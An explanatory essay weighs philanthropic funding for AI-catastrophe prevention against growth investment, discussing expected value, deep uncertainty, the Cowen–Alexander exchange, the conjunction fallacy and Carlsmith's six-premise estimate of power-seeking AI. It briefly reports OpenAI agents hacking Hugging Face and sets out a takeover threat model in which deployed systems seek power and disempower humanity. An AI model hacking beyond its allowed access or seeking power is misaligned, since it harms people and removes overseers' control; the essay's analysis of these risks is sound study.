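# Epistemic humility and the choice between preventing AI catastrophe and investing in growth

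## The choice and the terms in which it is argued

Philanthropists and governments with money for the common good can spend it on targeted work or growth investment. *Targeted work* is spending intended to lower the chance of one named kind of catastrophe, in this debate mainly one caused by AI, such as the loss of human control over an advanced AI system. *Growth investment* is spending intended to raise general prosperity and knowledge, for instance through scientific research and better-run institutions, without aiming to prevent any particular catastrophe.

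Nobody can forecast the effects of preventing AI catastrophe or investing in growth with much accuracy, and advocates of the two disagree about what a donor should conclude from that. Both camps recommend epistemic humility, which means holding a belief no more firmly than the evidence allows. Advocates of growth tend to argue that because people cannot foresee the next disaster, they should make society better able to cope with any disaster. Advocates of work to prevent AI catastrophe reply that it is worth some effort now to prevent a disaster that nobody can rule out and nobody could repair afterwards, even if its probability is a guess.

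### The next sum of money

The choice is about where the next sum of money should go, not how the world should divide all its spending. Someone may think that science has done far more good than AI safety research ever will and still give the next million dollars to AI safety, because science already has a great deal of money and another million might change little there. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes a similar argument. According to *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find, by evidence and argument, where money and work do the most good), he estimates that general efforts to improve the long-term future receive tens of thousands of times more funding than efforts against specific threats. This ratio is at best suggestive, because the choice depends on what the next dollar buys,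 and a field with more money may also have more good opportunities left.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees will also have fortunes to give away, but most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and it is not yet clear what they will fund.

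Some of that money could go to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, recently gave $160 million to a new organisation in this field. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Governments pay for such research too. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million created by the UK AI Security Institute. Part of the money comes from OpenAI, and grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million. Other targeted work consists of evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and governance, which covers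 laws, standards and agreements between states.

On the growth side, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) committed the same grant-maker to spending at least $120 million over three years. Berger and Reid start from the familiar economic point that ideas drive long-run growth because any number of people can use an idea, such as penicillin, at once. They argue that rules that slow research or building also slow growth. One organisation they support, the Institute for Progress, worked with the US National Science Foundation to test new ways of funding high-risk research. Another, Open New York, helped pass a zoning reform that the city's planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. Advocates of growth also want rich countries to admit more scientists and engineers from abroad.

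### Catastrophe, expected value and the far future

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The notion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of intelligent life from Earth suffering "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A plague that killed a tenth of humanity and then passed would be horrible but not existential, while a worldwide tyranny that never ended could be existential even if humanity survived it.

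*Expected value* is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise saves nobody, has an expected value of 100 lives. Someone who decides purely by expected value is indifferent between that grant and one that saves 100 people for certain. Many people prefer one of the two, and much of the dispute over AI risk is about whether that preference is a mistake.

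*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in choosing what to do. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger version, on which these effects matter most, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They define the far future as everything from about a century from now onwards, and their central case is a society deciding how to spend money that can go to any cause.

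### The two products

The value of targeted work is a product of two quantities:

Value of targeted work = Δp × L

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the grant causes, and L is the value lost if the catastrophe happens. The formula follows from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's observation in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) that an existential risk of x% reduces the expected value of the future by x%. Let V be the value of a future without catastrophe, and suppose that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If catastrophe has probability p, the expected value of the future is (1 − p) × V. A grant that lowers p by Δp raises this to (1 − p + Δp) × V, a gain of Δp × V. If the survivors of a catastrophe would still have lives worth something, L is V minus the value that remains.

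Growth investment has a value that builds up year by year:

Value of growth investment = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

Each g is the difference between how well the world does in that year with the grant and how well it would have done without it, and T is the number of years for which a difference remains. When the yearly gain is constant, the sum is g × T. Beckstead's example of the light bulb shows why T can be short. If Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later, so most of what he gave the world was the extra years of electric light before then. Beckstead calls this speeding up development and contrasts it with a trajectory change, which alters where the world is heading. He offers the US Constitution as a likely example of a trajectory change, because different framers could easily have written a different document, and the one we have is hard to amend. A grant that improves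 an institution might have a short T or a long one.

Almost none of these quantities is known. For targeted work, nobody knows p or how much a given grant would reduce it. The second unknown is the problem's *tractability*, meaning how much it shrinks for each additional unit of money or work. Even the sign of Δp is uncertain, since research meant to make AI safe could also make it more capable and bring dangerous systems forward. L is even more uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill reproduce estimates of the number of future lives that range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread through the galaxy. For growth, the unknowns are the yearly gain, how long it lasts, and whether some of what growth makes possible does harm.

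Greaves and MacAskill estimate that anti-malarial bed nets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 million saves about 25,000 people. Suppose, for illustration, that a $100 million growth grant does as much good. Targeted work that costs the same does better if Δp × L exceeds 25,000 lives. With L at 10¹⁴, a fall in the probability of catastrophe (Δp) of one in four billion is enough. With L at 10⁴⁵, the threshold is so small that it is hard to attach any meaning to it, and no experiment could distinguish a grant that meets it from one that does nothing. Someone who doubts that lives that may never begin should count as much as lives saved will use a much smaller L, and so will need a much larger Δp.

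The formulas give each kind of grant one term when each should have both, so they don't show that targeted work is better. Alignment research may produce useful technology, and growth may change the chance of catastrophe. Growth may lower that chance if richer societies are steadier and better prepared, or raise it if they reach dangerous inventions sooner. If L is as large as longtermists think, the yearly gains matter very little, and the choice depends on which grant lowers p by more. A longtermist who thinks growth does can therefore favour it, as some do.

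### Broad and targeted attempts

Beckstead also supplied the usual vocabulary for this debate. Broad attempts to shape the far future "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", meaning the indirect consequences of an ordinary good deed, as when a child cured of blindness grows up to be more productive and makes other people better off. Targeted attempts aim at more specific effects on the far future, or at a narrow class of ripple effects. He gives better education for talented young people as an example of a very broad attempt and stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth as a very targeted one. He sees a spectrum between them, with something like teaching children to be good stewards of the future in the middle.

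This spectrum combines two measures. The EA Forum entry distinguishes the number of steps in the causal chain from the number of paths through which an effect can arrive. Bed nets save lives in a few steps along a single path: somebody distributes them, somebody hangs them up, and mosquitoes no longer bite. Promoting peace could lower existential risk through many paths, each with many steps. A plan can also be indirect without being broad, as when influencing one treaty may need a dozen things to go right in sequence.

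Real grants are often hard to place on the spectrum. Money that trains civil servants to understand AI may be meant to prevent loss of control, but the same officials will handle fraud, unemployment and public procurement, so the training will still be useful if the feared catastrophe was never possible. Vaccine science improves health wherever there is infectious disease, so most people would call it growth investment, but fast vaccines also defend against engineered pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity names viruses engineered with AI tools among the biggest risks to humanity, and treats biological defence as catastrophe prevention.

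Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) relays a call for proposals that is even harder to classify. The call offers $10–30 million for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, with attention to both risks and benefits in poorer countries. It excludes projects that only build new AI tools for health. Advances in AI prompted the funding, but much of what it protects is ordinary welfare. Labels are little help in judging grants like these, so one has to ask in how many ways a grant could do good, and how much of that good would remain if the donor's view of the future proved wrong.

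### Known odds, uncertain odds and deep uncertainty

People say "nobody knows" about several situations that call for different treatment. With a fair die, we know that each face has a one in six chance, and only the outcome is uncertain. More often the odds are uncertain too, but there is a record from which to estimate them, as with natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whom Greaves and MacAskill cite, infer from our species' survival for over 200,000 years that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is about one in 87,000 or lower. The estimate is rough, but more evidence would improve it, and people who disagree can at least point to the same record.

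*Deep uncertainty* is a state in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, which model, probabilities or values to use. Catastrophe from AI fits this description well because it has no past frequency, and people dispute which historical events resemble it and how much weight unborn generations deserve. Some theorists respond with an *imprecise probability*, a range of probabilities used when the evidence does not single out one number.

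The long-term effects of investing in growth are also deeply uncertain. Economists can roughly estimate the odds of different returns from a research programme over the next decade because they have past programmes to study. They cannot do the same for its effects three centuries from now, since many economies have grown steadily for only about 200 years. A fair comparison must hold spending on growth and on AI safety to the same standard over the same period. In practice, people often compare growth's well-documented near-term returns with AI safety's speculative far-term returns, or count distant benefits for only one of them.

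### The parties

Effective altruism began with work on global poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve distant suffering, and in 2007 a new charity, GiveWell, began ranking others by the evidence for their results. Ord and William MacAskill started a society of committed donors at Oxford in 2009, and the movement took its name in 2011. Concern for the far future developed alongside the work on poverty. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the worst thing about human extinction would be the loss of everything that might have followed, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a tiny reduction in that risk outweighs a long delay in progress. The movement's reputation suffered when one of its best-known donors, the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Longtermist effective altruists are now the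 main advocates of targeted work on AI.

Progress studies is younger. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called in 2019 for a new discipline under that name to study why some places and periods advance so much faster than others, and how to bring about more such advances. *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (Daniel, 2021) compares the two movements from the effective altruist side, and Jason Crawford, a leading writer on progress, accepted the comparison as a good one. Both movements regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain for human welfare. People in progress studies worry most that science is slowing down and growth may end. Effective altruists list the hydrogen bomb alongside the Industrial Revolution as a turning point, and want to speed up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Crawford is sympathetic to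 that in principle, but says he does not know what it would mean in practice.

Cowen shares more with longtermists than his conclusions suggest. He and Parfit argued against giving people less weight merely because they live later. But he doubts that anyone can do much about existential risk, and he expects advanced civilisation to last perhaps another 600 or 700 years, which reduces L and makes faster growth in the meantime look like the better goal. In the discussion below Daniel's comparison, a blogger who corresponded with Cowen reports that he accepts the importance of the far future and thinks it still favours the practical work of improving institutions.

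Some critics reject numerical estimates of AI risk altogether. The physicist David Deutsch, who draws on Karl Popper, holds that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. On this view, a probability for an invention that does not yet exist has no basis. Crawford's objection is less sweeping. He is "always wary of multiplying very small numbers by very large numbers" and then reasoning about the product, though he is unsure whether this describes the longtermist argument fairly. Both positions allow for a nonzero risk but imply that Δp × L is no basis for spending money, so these critics need some other account of how to choose.

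Some philanthropists fund both AI safety and growth. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have paid for work on AI safety for about a decade, as Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts, while the largest share of their giving has gone to global health. Their foundation, Good Ventures, also put $60 million into the fund for growth that Berger and Reid announced.

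## What humility about the future does and does not imply

People who call for humility about AI catastrophe want at least three different things. Some want forecasters to move their probabilities towards a *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened. Some want a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Others care less about the probability and distrust any act whose benefit depends on a long argument. A donor can accept one of these demands without the others, and each affects the choice between targeted work and growth investment differently.

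### Base rates, ranges and long arguments

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, contains the blunt argument that humanity has never gone extinct, so the base rate of human extinction is zero, and any estimate of the threat from a technology should start there. Other forecasters make a milder correction. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), the writer gave probabilities to eleven disputed claims about AI and used them to calculate a risk of about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to the writer, who then allowed for biases and for factors the calculation had left out. This lowered the estimate to 3.38%, dividing the odds by about 17. A year later, the writer had changed some of the eleven probabilities and settled on 17.42%.

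Whether such a cut in the estimated risk matters depends on how many lives are at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that a $100 million grant for AI safety would remove one part in 100,000 of whatever risk there is, and count only the 8 billion or so people now alive. If the risk is 37.5%, the grant saves 30,000 lives in expectation, more than the 25,000 that the same money might save through bed nets or an equally good growth grant. If the risk is 3.38%, it saves only about 2,700. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the grant saves 375 million lives in expectation at the higher risk and 34 million at the lower one, far more than the alternatives in both cases.

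Now suppose the donor treats the two figures as the ends of a range. If only present people count, the safety grant saves between 2,700 and 30,000 lives, which could be more or fewer than the growth grant's 25,000. The range doesn't support choosing growth, because it leaves the two grants unranked, and the donor needs another rule to decide between them.

Many complaints about extinction percentages are calls for a range, or for no number at all. Public argument about the percentages intensified in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objected that people in the industry were putting probabilities on things for which they had no framework. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that hardly anyone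 had asked where the insiders' claims came from. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had called that "not unreasonable". Both articles' complaints may be fair. But a critic who moves from "you can't put a number on this" to "so it's tiny" is also making an estimate, and if there are no grounds for 10%, there are none for 0.01% either.

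Distrust of long arguments affects estimates of Δp, the difference a grant makes to the probability of catastrophe, but not estimates of that probability itself. Someone could think that AI has a 30% chance of ending in disaster and still refuse to fund a plan that works only if AI develops in one particular way, a technique tested on today's systems works on later ones, and the right company adopts it. Among grants to prevent catastrophe, this kind of humility favors testing whether a current model helps people make weapons over developing a theory of how to control minds that nobody has built, because the theory takes a longer argument to justify. Among growth grants, it favors research on crop yields over a reform of universities meant to improve government in the year 2200, for the same reason.

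### Cowen's argument of March 2023

The best-known appeal to humility against worry about AI mixes these demands together. Cowen (2023) made it in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a 27 March post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The argument runs roughly as follows, in numbered steps.

1. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea of the changes they would bring. People are bad at predicting even the medium-term effects of radical technologies.
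2. Destruction is easier to describe than continued order. Anyone can say "boom", but it is hard to explain how a whole society will go on hanging together.
3. So the longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become, and the more they believe, wrongly, that they can predict it.
4. Doom from AI is therefore one distant possibility among many others that are just as distant.
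5. It should not stop us, and "we should take the plunge".

Cowen recommends an attitude he calls "radical agnosticism". In the post, he argues against halting or slowing AI, but he also says that he favours constructive work on alignment and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. A donor could therefore accept his whole argument and still fund alignment research.

The history in step 1 is largely right, but it concerns long-term effects. Nobody in 1450 could have foreseen the Wars of Religion or the scientific revolution. Nobody foresaw that fire, another of Cowen's examples, would lead to steelmaking, but people must have learned very early that it burns. People can know a technology's main hazard even when they can predict almost none of its long-term effects.

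Steps 2 and 3 describe a plausible bias. If long discussion makes people gloomy whatever the facts, then the gloom of people who have discussed AI for years is weak evidence of danger, though it isn't evidence of safety either. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that worry about AI would persist even if the true risk were very small, because nobody can rule out misaligned AI the way astronomers can measure orbits and become confident that no large asteroid will hit us soon. The essay grants that the special worry about AI may largely reflect how hard the risk is to analyse, but denies that this makes the worry irrational. One of Cowen's own remarks also suggests a bias in the other direction. He says that most of us, having lived through unusually calm decades, are psychologically unable to imagine living through great historical change. Such people would tend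 to underrate catastrophes along with every other upheaval.

### The Popperian premise

Cowen writes that at some point one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" must take over. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper offered something closer to a proof that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can predict by scientific means what people will come to know, because anyone who could would know it already.

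David Deutsch builds on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), distinguishing prediction, which follows from good explanations, from prophecy, the claim to know what nobody can yet know. He thinks prophecy tends towards pessimism because we can often foresee problems but not their solutions, which depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Malthus, for example, saw that population was growing but could not foresee modern farming. Deutsch's argument supports Cowen's third step better than the ease of saying "boom" does. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, used the same premise to criticize longtermism in 2020. He objected that Greaves and MacAskill put guesses about the remote future into the same calculation as measured results for bed nets, as if they were equally reliable.

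*The Problem with Existential Risk Dialogue in Regards to AGI* (2024), a blog post, draws a similar premise from biology. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman claims that nobody can write down laws of motion for evolution because nobody can list in advance everything that living things might become, whereas a physicist can list every position a particle might occupy. The blogger thinks that this also undermines confident talk about AI.

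Popper's argument shows that nobody can know the content of a future discovery, but people can often estimate how frequently discoveries of some kind will come. A drug company, for example, may expect a certain share of its trials to succeed without knowing which ones. Some dangers also depend on what existing systems already do rather than on new knowledge. Deutsch contrasts visible problems with invisible solutions, but some problems are invisible too. In 1800 nobody foresaw either the cheap fertiliser that would feed billions or the hydrogen bomb.

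The premise counts more strongly against particular grants. Alignment research aimed at a kind of AI that nobody has designed may address the wrong problems, which is a reason to expect a small Δp. A donor who funds basic science doesn't have to guess which discovery will matter, which is an advantage for growth. But the donor still has to assume that the discoveries will do more good than harm overall, and a Popperian is no better informed about that than anyone else.

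### Ignorance does not show safety

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too thinks that we will probably survive, but he objects to inferring this from our ignorance.

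Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have meant. Perhaps things that kill all of humanity are so rare that we should start with a very low probability and raise it only on strong evidence. Alexander replies that we have no base rate for alien starships, or for AI more capable than humans, because neither has ever arrived. People can try to take a base rate from a *reference class*, a set of past cases, but they will find more than one. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which suggests a rate of 0%. But by his count, species in the human family have given rise to more intelligent successors about a dozen times, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a rate of 100%.

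Neither record is long enough to support a flat 0% or 100%. If something has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen in the next one as (s + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. The formula is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the choice of reference class.

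Both reference classes are poor comparisons for AI. Most inventions did nothing until somebody used them, and nobody would be here to record one that had killed everyone, so the absence of such a disaster is less reassuring than it looks. Successor species are a worse comparison. Australopithecines did not design or test *Homo habilis*, and a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* improves on simply counting past inventions by giving a reason for their record: people make technology safe as they build it, because otherwise nobody would use it. That explains aircraft and boilers well, because people survived their failures and could fix the designs, but it offers no reassurance about a failure that nobody survives.

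One could refuse to pick a single reference class. *X-Risk Agnosticism*, another EA Forum essay, lists several more ways to estimate existential risk, including extrapolating from humanity's record of survival, deferring to experts on each danger, and judging the arguments directly. Another is to start from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens, which might mean that something usually destroys civilisations before they spread. Someone who doesn't know which method is right can give each some weight. A person who puts 90% on the inventions and 10% on the successor species gets a risk of about 10%, and even a 1% weight on the species gives about 2%. So a little doubt about the comforting class keeps the estimate well above zero. The drawback of averaging is that anyone who gives some weight to every frightening comparison will always find a reason to worry.

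Alexander also considers a rule that treats a danger as having zero probability if nobody can demonstrate it. His example is the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Doctors found no study showing that the virus spread between humans and told people there was no evidence that it did. There was no evidence against it either, and the virus spread very well. Alexander says that without proof either way, we have to make a best guess. This is surely right as an account of belief, but burdens of proof apply to actions. A court acquits a defendant who is probably guilty, and a regulator keeps a promising drug off the market until the trials are finished, but neither pretends that the probability of guilt, or of the drug working, is zero.

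### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

At the end of his reply, Alexander goes further and says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different figure needs to make a specific case for it. Under this rule, someone who knew nothing about AI would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, which would make them more alarmed than most people.

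Assigning 50% to any claim we know nothing about gives different answers depending on how the question is put. If a bloxor can be greeblic, trelbic or vonnish but never two of these at once, someone who knows nothing else has the same grounds for assigning 50% to each, and the total comes to 150%. Giving each a third avoids the contradiction, but then "greeblic" is no longer at 50%. The same problem arises when a period of time is divided up. Applied once to whether AI will destroy humanity this century, the rule gives a 50% chance of survival. Applied to each of ten decades in turn, assuming we have survived so far, it gives a one in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. Alexander rejects the idea that doom is unlikely because it is one item on a long list of scenarios, since nobody has divided the future into equally likely parts. The same objection applies to the 50% estimate, because "doom"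 and "no doom" are not equally likely parts either.

A person who knew nothing would do better to give the whole range from 0 to 1 than to choose the middle. Alexander can still demand a specific case, but an estimate of 50% needs one as much as an estimate of 1%. His own 33% doesn't depend on defaulting to the middle. He says he reached it by thinking about the question for a long time, which is what Cowen distrusts.

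### What people can justify doing

Cowen's argument is stronger about what to do than about the probability of doom. He declines to argue about that probability on the terms of people who think it high, and much of his post is about whether to halt or slow AI. Even if he granted Alexander's 33% estimate, a halt would help only if it lowered the risk, and people who cannot foresee the effects of AI cannot easily foresee the effects of a halt. It might give safety researchers time. It might also let China take the lead, which Cowen fears, or delay the help that AI could give against other existential risks. If a halt is as likely to raise the risk to 36% as to lower it to 30%, it has no expected effect on the risk, leaving only its downsides. Similarly, in the starship example, ignorance about the aliens is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't help us decide whether to hail the ship, hide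 from it or fire on it.

Restricting AI development involves coercion. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) holds that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. People who want to restrict others do bear a burden of proof. They owe them reasons that the others can check, and Cowen's mocking example of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" would not qualify. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could ask it for reasons too. Uncertainty about the future doesn't settle who has to justify themselves first, because that is a question of political principle.

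Cowen expects the retort that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that we cannot stay on the ground. In his view, Americans have long enjoyed their country's dominance and an absence of truly radical technological change, but this calm is ending whatever we do. The economics blogger Noah Smith liked the post but thought radical technological change had been under way for more than a decade (Smith 2023). Even if Cowen is right about the calm, his answer is incomplete. Passengers who have to fly may still be able to choose their plane and departure time, and the end of the calm doesn't make fast and slow development equally dangerous.

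The case for precaution also needs fewer steps than it did in 2023. Talking Points Memo, though it scorns the percentages, says that developers are quickly advancing a technology that often does things they did not intend. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira discusses one such case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an event like that, the argument for testing and containing such systems is short, though the argument that AI could cause extinction is still longer.

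Cowen's case about acts applies to donors mainly when their grants promote a halt. It applies much less to alignment work, because a grant for research or testing coerces nobody. Fist and Khan take a middle course in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, a response to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They admit to "substantial uncertainty" and warn that slowing AI could do society a great deal of harm, but they still want the government to prepare now, through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. Both work at the Institute for Progress, which the growth fund described by Berger and Reid supports, so even within the growth camp uncertainty can be a reason to work on AI risk.

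### The same rule for growth

Cowen says that anyone redoing history would accept the printing press "in a heartbeat", despite the religious wars and the writings of Hitler and Lenin. He is no doubt right, but he has five and a half centuries of hindsight. A radical agnostic in 1450 would have had no grounds for expecting the good to exceed the harm. Yet Cowen predicts that with AI the good will considerably outweigh the bad, in the same post in which he says that nobody can see that far ahead. His wider case for growth draws on the record of past progress, which may well support the prediction. But if he relies on that record, he is using past inventions as a reference class for AI and is no longer agnostic.

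Advocates of growth can still point to near-term benefits that people have measured in similar cases, such as cheaper energy or better medicines, and the argument that a grant will produce them often has few steps. But if they hold AI safety to a strict standard, they cannot also claim confidence that growth today will make civilisation wiser or safer in several hundred years. Cowen's own expectation of how many centuries civilisation has left is a forecast of the same kind. A consistent agnostic would leave the far future out of both calculations, counting only the first few decades of benefits from growth and the value of targeted work in protecting people alive now and their children. That removes the astronomical numbers on which longtermists rely, but it doesn't by itself put growth ahead.

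### Cowen since 2023

Cowen's doubts about AI doom are older than his post. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces part of a talk he gave at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, in which he wondered how fear of AI had become mixed up with a movement that fights malaria. His later statements show little change on that point but more willingness to make predictions. Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, foresee both an age of unprecedented flourishing and a crisis about what it is to be a person. According to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026), he told an audience that human bottlenecks would limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, and that jobs would change radically without mass unemployment. These are medium-term forecasts about a radical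 technology, and in 2023 he said nobody was good at making such forecasts.

Cowen also proposes a new test for the pessimists, which is to back their forecasts with trades. If they are right, he argues, signs of approaching disaster should move markets before the disaster comes. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, paid off well. Bullish advice is consistent with their worry, since a person who expects AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous also expects it to sell. Shapira, who shares the worry, partly agrees with Cowen about interest rates. People who expected to die soon would have less reason to save, and that should push rates up.

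Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* explains why prices may be a poor guide to AI's dangers. Fear of hacking has helped raise the share prices of cyber-security firms, so markets reflect the milder dangers. But insurers struggle to price the rest because the threats are new and there is little evidence about them, and a body that writes standard terms for the industry has released a template that excludes damage by generative AI from many claims. The challenge also fits badly with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, traders can't either, so calm markets are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

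In the summer of 2026, Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. He thought that even if one or more of the big AI companies went bankrupt, the foundation they build on would remain and keep growing. This is another forecast, and a confident one. If it is right, money spent on promoting a halt will mostly be wasted, and the case for alignment research becomes stronger, because the systems will arrive whether or not anyone has learned to control them.

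## Whether detailed scenarios deserve less weight

Cowen's jibe about nine-part arguments rests on sound arithmetic. Each detail a forecaster adds to a story about the future gives it another way to be wrong, yet people often find the detailed version easier to believe. That is a reason to distrust vivid accounts of how AI could end in disaster. But any one detailed story can be much less likely than the whole class of stories that end the same way.

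### Why detail persuades

The *conjunction rule* is that the probability of two things both happening cannot exceed the probability of either one: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, a year can't have more days with both rain and wind than days with rain.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily break this rule. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, to 142 undergraduates and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be right, but 85% chose it. When the researchers asked another group which of the two they would bet on, 56% still made the mistake. So did 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

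Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. People can make the same mistake when one detail is a plausible cause of another. When asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the researchers made the man over 55 a different person, unconnected with the first.

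They also tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about the following year. Half gave the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half gave the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, and averaged 3.1%. That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (All four averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.)

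No forecaster in Istanbul broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. The 0.47% may have been too high because the invasion made a diplomatic break too easy to imagine, or the 0.14% may have been too low because the forecasters who heard nothing about Poland failed to think of the most likely cause. Estimates of AI risk can go wrong in both ways, since a vivid story can make an estimate too high and a bare question about "catastrophe" can make it too low.

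Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory from results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but it tends to get a higher estimate. This is the *unpacking effect*. Spelling out the alternatives to an event, by contrast, lowers the probability that people give it.

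An essay that lists ten ways for AI to kill everyone can therefore raise its readers' estimates without telling them anything new, and a list of ten ways for humanity to survive can lower them. The effect is not universal. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which people's estimates for the parts sometimes added up to more than their estimate for the whole and sometimes to less, so subtracting a fixed amount from every detailed forecast won't correct for unpacking. Spelling out both sides in similar detail before choosing a number is safer.

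### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid being carried along by the story of AI catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the story into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
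|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
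| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. None of the premises looks far-fetched by itself, and a reader who judged the whole story by how plausible it felt might well have given it a much higher probability. Multiplying helps correct for the conjunction fallacy, which leads people to judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

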